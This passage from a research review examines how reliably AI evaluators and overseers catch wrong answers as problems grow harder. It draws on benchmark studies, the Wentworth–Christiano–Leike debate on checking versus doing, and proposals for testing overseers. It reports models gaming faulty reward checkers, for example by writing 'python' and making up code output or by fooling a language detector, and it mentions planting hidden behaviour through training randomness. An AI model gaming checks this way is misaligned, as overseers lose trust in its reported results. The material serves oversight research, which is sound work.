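The best total, 170 out of 500 (34%), beat the previous record of 33%, set by a model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. When the solver was also given the hard questions and the evaluator's scores, it solved only two more hard problems than with reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, which could be luck. With another learning method, adding the hard questions reduced the number of hard problems solved to 28. So the evidence that an evaluator can help select answers to hard problems is much stronger than the evidence that it can train a solver to produce them.

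A smaller experiment with programming problems had similar results. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose from 16 programs. This raised the larger model's success rate from 6% to 11% on interview problems, and from 1 out of 100 to 3 out of 100 on competition problems.

The experimenters had the answers to the hard problems throughout. They didn't use these answers in the training rewards, but they used 500 separate problems from all five levels to choose which version of each solver to keep, something a developer without any answers to hard problems couldn't do.

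They also judged the evaluator by how much it improved the solver's results and didn't report how often it was wrong about a solution. An evaluator can help choose between answers and still be bad at judging a single one. For example, an evaluator that scores right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 will always choose correctly between them, but an overseer who accepts anything above 0.5 will accept every wrong answer.

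### Counting the evaluator's mistakes

Later studies measured those mistakes directly. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the first faulty step, if any, in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A model scores well only if it finds the first mistake in faulty solutions and passes the sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

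Like Sun and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues trained an evaluator on people's judgments of solutions to MATH problems, but they included the hard levels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that it scored 63 on MATH, 51 on a set of olympiad problems and 44 on a harder set called Omni-MATH. It therefore lost much, but not all, of its skill on the harder problems.

Part of the drop comes from harder solutions being harder for any evaluator to mark, whatever its training data. GPT-4o, a general model without this special training, also fell, from 64 on MATH to 54 on Omni-MATH. Someone would need to train a similar evaluator on olympiad solutions to find out how much better hard training data would be.

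A newer 7-billion-parameter evaluator from the Qwen series did better, scoring 66 on Omni-MATH. But a 72-billion-parameter version scored 78 on ProcessBench as a whole and only 37 on the same task when Pandit and colleagues tested it on their recent olympiad proofs. Much stronger solvers wrote those proofs, so either the problems or the solvers could explain the drop.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these two explanations. They had 15 models answer questions with known answers and judge one another's work without seeing the answer key. On harder problems, the evaluators rejected more of the correct answers but didn't consistently accept more of the wrong ones. They often worked out their own answer, got it wrong and then marked the solver against it.

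Stronger solvers raised the false acceptance rate. On the same mathematics problems, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, while strong solvers more often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

A series of tests that makes the problems harder but keeps the same solver could therefore miss the main danger. The gains from selection also shrank for the strongest solvers, but Sun and colleagues' solvers were fairly weak and got at most about a third of the test problems right in one attempt. However, the evaluators that Zhou and colleagues tested had no special training in marking, and newer models may do better.

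An answer key also becomes a weaker check as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 3.5% for school arithmetic problems and 52% for the harder Omni-MATH problems. An experimenter who checks only the final answer would count these faulty solutions as correct. The solvers were open models from 2024, so the rates may be lower now.

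Even experts with doctoral-level knowledge hesitated over the harder solutions, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed on where the first mistake was. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge, so an evaluator's score on it is probably too high.

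Other test sets may be too clean in a different way. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on simple statements about which number is larger. They then used the probe to choose between a right and a wrong solution to each arithmetic word problem. In some tests, they picked one of the two solutions at random and added a distraction, such as extra punctuation or a note that a character in the prompt agreed with that solution.

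The probe did worse when the distraction was prominent. Canavan and colleagues also mixed the arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the probe would give them middling scores. No method they tried, including several that use no labels, handled these difficulties reliably. They argue that results on ordinary benchmarks are too optimistic, because real work contains both persuasive distractions and questions without a clear answer.

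### When the model has to find the question

All these experiments tell the model what to do. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gives the solver a stack of invented documents, such as receipts, letters and notes on the backs of photographs. The instructions are only to work out what the record requires and do it. The documents hide a logic puzzle and a rule for acting on its solution, for example by registering a shipment or holding it.

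Each puzzle has a planted solution. Eisner's program proves that no other solution fits, and that removing any clue would allow another one. The solver succeeds only if it recovers every fact and takes the right action. Each puzzle also comes in a version that states the question, so Eisner could measure how much stating it helps.

Most of the 25 models did 9 to 37 percentage points better when given the question. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash gained the most, with a plausible range of 30 to 45 points. Grok-4.6 did equally well either way, and GPT-6 Sol did 14 points worse with the question. Eisner suggests that stating the question can interfere with some models, but each model received only one set of instructions, so the wording may have caused the drop.

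The comparison has incomplete data for some models because content filters blocked 585 of the 600 puzzles for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 30% of them for Claude Opus 5. There is also no human baseline. The puzzles hide the question from the model, but not the fact that there is one and that it has a definite answer. A researcher looking for a good problem doesn't know whether there is one to find or whether it has a definite answer.

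The table compares the studies by what they made hard, who knew the answers and whether anyone measured an evaluator's errors.

| Study | What the experimenters made hard | Who knew the answer | Evaluator's errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Questions that people find harder than the training examples | Experimenters, from existing answer keys | No evaluator |
| Kordi and colleagues | Questions that models more often get wrong | Experimenters, from existing answer keys | No evaluator |
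| Sun and colleagues | Higher levels of competition mathematics and programming | Experimenters, who also used some hard answers to choose between versions | No, only the effect on solvers |
| Zheng and colleagues | Solutions to harder mathematics problems | Experts with reference solutions | Yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | Recent olympiad proofs by strong solvers | Experts with official solutions | Yes |
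| Zhou and colleagues | Problem difficulty and solver strength, separately | Experimenters, from existing answer keys | Yes, with false acceptances counted separately |
| Canavan and colleagues | Distractions, and questions with no right answer | Experimenters, except where no answer exists | Yes, but mainly as overall performance |
| Eisner | Finding the question | The program that built the puzzle | No evaluator |

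## Whether known-answer results carry over when evaluation is the hard part

An experimenter can train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones only if somebody knows the answers to the hard ones. Overseers mostly have to judge answers when nobody knows the correct one yet. Whether the experiments are useful to overseers depends partly on whether checking work is easier than doing it, which is an older dispute.

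### Is checking easier than doing?

People who say that checking an answer is easier than producing one often have NP problems in mind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, and offers the counterexample of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. For example, a program might hash every 256-bit input in turn, stop if one of them gives a certain output, and otherwise start again. It stops only if that output has a 256-bit preimage, and nobody has a feasible way to find out whether a randomly chosen output has one.

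Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, replied that an overseer doesn't have to accept hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously stop. Christiano thinks most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience, not from NP. For example, people review papers faster than they write them, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

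Wentworth doubts that sending back unclear cases helps against someone trying to fool the overseer, who will look for bad cases that seem fine. He also thinks reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write one under that rule either. He thinks an overseer can have a second AI system look for flaws and then only has to confirm the ones it finds. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. From looking at some entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

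Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth comes out some other way. If nobody can follow Alice's argument that a system is vulnerable, for example, she can still prove it by breaking in. Researchers could also look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, which would give overseers a series of increasingly difficult known-answer tests.

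However, confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. Wentworth can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper overlooks a particular point, but not its claim that the paper overlooks nothing. In his example from biology, some sources give about 1 millisecond as the time cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after releasing them, and others give about 10. He believes the experiments behind the first figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. Other laboratories could repeat both experiments and get the same numbers without correcting the mistake.

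Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. For example, he has often got a sore neck at a desk because the screen was at an awkward angle he hadn't noticed. Makers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects similar results when people delegate alignment research to AI, with hard-to-check properties becoming the bottleneck. He suggests these may include whether a system is strategically deceiving people or building another AI system.

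Commenters replied that Wentworth's argument answers a different claim, since a buyer who can't spot every fault in a refrigerator is still better off buying one than building one. They also replied that people can check for some forms of deception. But Wentworth's argument needs only one property that is both hard to check and necessary for survival, and a buyer's success with refrigerators is weak evidence about whether such a property exists. Commenters also disputed the post's account of Christiano's views, and Christiano did not reply there.

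### Leike's case that research is easier to evaluate

Leike makes the optimistic case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He uses consumer products too, and points out that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He adds that poor products often flood the market when buyers can't evaluate them, as with nutritional supplements.

For research, his main evidence is the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. That is better than chance, but it doesn't show how often both committees were wrong.

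Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point about human research, but review methods that work between colleagues may not work on the output of a model trained on reviewers' approval.

Leike accepts that answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss the flaw in the training code. If the reviewer can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

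At his 2023 talk, Leike said it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. An audience member brought up digital signatures, which work the other way round. They are very hard to produce without the secret signing key, but anyone can verify them. Both kinds of signature do the same job, but digital ones are easy to check because cryptographers designed them to be, starting from an exact definition of a valid signature. Leike thought exceptions matter only if they include the work we are interested in, and he believes alignment research is not an exception.

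Even if he is right that evaluation is easier, it isn't necessarily reliable. Twelve hours is much less than 1,000, but an overseer can't work out from that ratio how many of the accepted papers are wrong.

### How many accepted answers are right

We can work that out from three numbers. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are right, a the false acceptance rate, and r the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

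p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and it checks 10,000 answers. If half of them are right, it accepts 4,500 right answers and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% of what it accepts is right. If only 1% are right, the same checker accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 15% of what it accepts is right.

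The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right when r is 10%.

| Share of answers that are right (p) | a = 0 | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 10% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 100% | 48% | 15% | 4% |

When only 1% of answers are right, the overseer would need a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 2,100 to bring the share of accepted answers that are right back to 95%. Being stricter can help. A checker that rejects half of the right answers but accepts only 0.5% of the wrong ones would raise that share from 15% to 50%. Christiano's advice to send back anything unclear is a good trade of this kind if the solver can easily try again. Strictness doesn't help with the wrong answers Wentworth is worried about, which look clearly right.

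Every accepted answer in the a = 0 column is right, however rare right answers are. Factoring belongs in this column. An experimenter can learn how p falls as factoring problems get harder, but the exact check fixes a at zero, and a is the number we most need to know for oversight.

A better solver doesn't remove the need for evaluation. Zhou and colleagues found that one evaluator accepted 32% of a weak solver's wrong answers and 83% of a strong solver's. Suppose the weak solver is right 30% of the time, the strong one 70%, and the evaluator rejects 10% of right answers from either. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the share that are right from 30% to 55% for the weak solver, but only from 70% to 72% for the strong one. The overseer would still do better with the strong solver's work, but would be relying almost entirely on that solver's own accuracy.

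### When the solver can try again

The formula assumes that the checker sees each answer once. If a solver can keep submitting answers until one passes, even a small false acceptance rate can make it likely that a wrong answer will eventually pass, whereas an exact checker would reject every wrong answer. If the solver can't answer a question and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, with independent errors, the chance that at least one has passed is 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100.

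Selection can still improve the average answer. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had small models write several stories for each prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. So these models could pick out stories that were better than the ones they usually wrote, at least by the judge's standards. This result doesn't show how often they would have approved a bad story.

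Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about what selection does to research. Wentworth argued that among possible ten-page proposals that would convince a human reviewer, only a tiny fraction are also correct, because correctness is an extra requirement. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, and that it hardly depends on how good the reviewer is, which suggests that it leaves out what matters. Wentworth answered that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals. Counting possible documents doesn't determine p in the formula, because no solver picks convincing documents at random. p could be high for a solver that tries to be correct and very low for one trained only to convince.

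Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the solver learns from the answers the checker accepts. Earlier studies mostly gave the checker random errors and concluded that these only slow training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors instead in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the right answers but based the rewards on a checker with a deliberate fault. With a faultless checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

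| Fault in the checker | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes random errors | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rose more slowly still |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
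| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to almost zero |

The models could learn to avoid wrongful rejections. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Wrongful acceptances did more damage because they rewarded something other than the right answer. The amount of damage depended on what behavior came with exploiting the fault. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still did the sum properly, but those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and made up its output.

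The false acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. When the checker accepted close answers, the rate rose to nearly 100% within about the first 50 of 500 training steps. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker accept close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered the initial rate but led to worse results. The false acceptance rate depends on the solver's wrong answers as well as on the checker, and training changes those answers.

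Using the exact checker in one step out of ten largely fixed the runs that had stopped improving. In the "python" case, accuracy still collapsed unless the exact checker was used in every second step. A developer without an exact checker can't use this remedy or measure the problem in the same way. The faults were simple and the models small, so the study shows what can happen but not how often it does.

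Motwani and colleagues saw something similar in story writing, where there are no exact answers. When they trained a model against a fixed marking scheme, its scores kept rising, but its win rate against the original model levelled off at 55% to 65%. When they instead compared stories in pairs and added a new criterion every 100 steps, the win rate reached about 75%. Human readers preferred the stories from this second method to the original model's about 70% of the time, which is better evidence than ratings from another model.

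### Keeping the answers from the overseer

Egashira and colleagues could learn about bad checkers only because they also had a perfect checker, which they did not use to set the rewards. This is the best argument that we can learn about oversight from known-answer problems. An experimenter can show an overseer the solver's answers, withhold the answer key, and count how many wrong answers the overseer accepts at each level of difficulty.

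Known answers also make large samples practical. If an overseer accepts none of 6,300 wrong answers, the experimenter can be about 95% confident that the false acceptance rate for such answers is below 1 in 2,100. A computer can quickly label that many wrong answers, whereas experts took hundreds of hours to mark the proofs for Pandit and colleagues.

The experimenter still has to guess what happens above the top of the ladder. If the overseer accepts 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of wrong answers on four successive levels, the figure for the next level might be 16%, or 60% if the overseer can no longer follow the arguments there.

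Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They distinguish the true task, which developers want an AI system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that predicts those results well may have learned what makes models honest, or only what the tests measure. To find out, somebody would have to judge the experiments it designs, but the developers wanted a proxy because that judgment was unreliable.

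The objection applies to overseers too. Suppose an overseer accepts 2% of wrong answers to mathematics problems. To find out whether the figure is also 2% for alignment research, an experimenter would need alignment research that is known to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could come to understand generalization well enough to predict it, or they could get better at evaluating the true task. Even a slow and expensive evaluation method could validate a proxy on a small sample, and developers could then train on the proxy.

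Known answers can provide some evidence even without such a method. If an overseer's error rate in mathematics predicted its error rate in code, and both predicted its error rate in biology, we could reasonably expect a similar rate in alignment research. But somebody knows the answers to all of those test tasks, which may make them different from the tasks that matter. *Alignment is not solved* contains a hint of this. Leike's best guess is that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks because the ones they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, the labelled tasks were a poor sample of fuzzy work.

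### Four ways to test an overseer

Experimenters have at least four ways to know an answer that the overseer doesn't.

| Test | Who knows the answer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer key | The experimenter, who has the key or planted the error | How the false acceptance rate changes with difficulty | Clear-cut questions, or errors somebody thought of |
| Trapdoor problem | Whoever holds the secret | Whether a solver stays truthful where the overseer can't check | Little for the overseer to judge |
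| Non-experts scored by experts | The experts, if they are right | Whether an oversight method helps on fuzzy tasks | The experts' own mistakes |
| Finished research | Whoever has seen the results | Whether an overseer can judge real research decisions | No results for the options nobody tried |

The first two are mostly limited to exact problems, though these can be too hard for any person to solve. The other two can use fuzzy questions, but only those that people have managed to judge or investigate.

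Withholding the answer key works only if the overseer has no exact check of their own. An overseer given two claimed factors can simply multiply them, so the experimenter has to use something like written proofs. Planting errors in real work, as Leike proposed, comes closer to ordinary oversight. In his team's trial with summaries, the people who planted the errors may have chosen fairly easy ones to find. Leike suggested having an AI system plant them instead, and making it as strong as the overseer's AI assistant so that the assistant can understand the errors. But that would also make it easier for the assistant to detect the tampering rather than the error itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. This would show which kinds of planted error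 go undetected, though an agent's unintended errors may be different.

Trapdoor problems can instead test whether a solver stays honest when the overseer can't check its answers. An experimenter could give a solver the secret primes and ask it which numbers are quadratic residues modulo their product. If the modulus is small, the overseer can factor it and check every answer, so the experimenter could reward the solver for telling the truth. The experimenter could then switch to a 617-digit modulus and count how often the solver still tells the truth when only the experimenter can check. Leike's example of an encrypted picture of a dog would also work, because anyone with the key can look at the picture. The experimenter can make the answers as hard for the overseer to check as they like. But an overseer without the primes can only guess or use an interactive proof, and neither is much like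 judging a research plan.

For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods such as debate on work that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts judge the work with and without the method, and experts then mark their verdicts. Leike considers this useful but limited to tasks where trustworthy experts exist. Experts' mistakes also limit how small an error rate the test can detect. Suppose half the answers are right and the experts mislabel 10% of each kind. A perfect overseer would then appear to have a false acceptance rate of 10%, because it would accept the right answers that the experts had labelled wrong. Real labels may be no better, judging by the disagreements among METR's maintainers and TASTE's researchers.

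Experimenters can judge an agent's work against the results of finished research instead of relying on an expert's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects completed after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have read about the outcome. An experimenter could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point, have it continue the project, and compare its progress with what the human researchers achieved. In another version, non-experts work on the problem with agents' help, and the experimenter varies how the team divides and reviews the work. Older and weaker models are useful for these tests because more research has appeared since their training data ended.

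To test an overseer on such a project, the experimenter would stop the record before an important decision and ask the overseer whether the agent's proposed next step is sound. The record shows how that step turned out only if the researchers took it. Otherwise, the experimenter would have to try it to find out. The published result may also be wrong, as many of the cancer studies seem to have been. And people are more likely to write up projects that worked, so an overseer who approved everything could look better on these records than on a new set of proposals.
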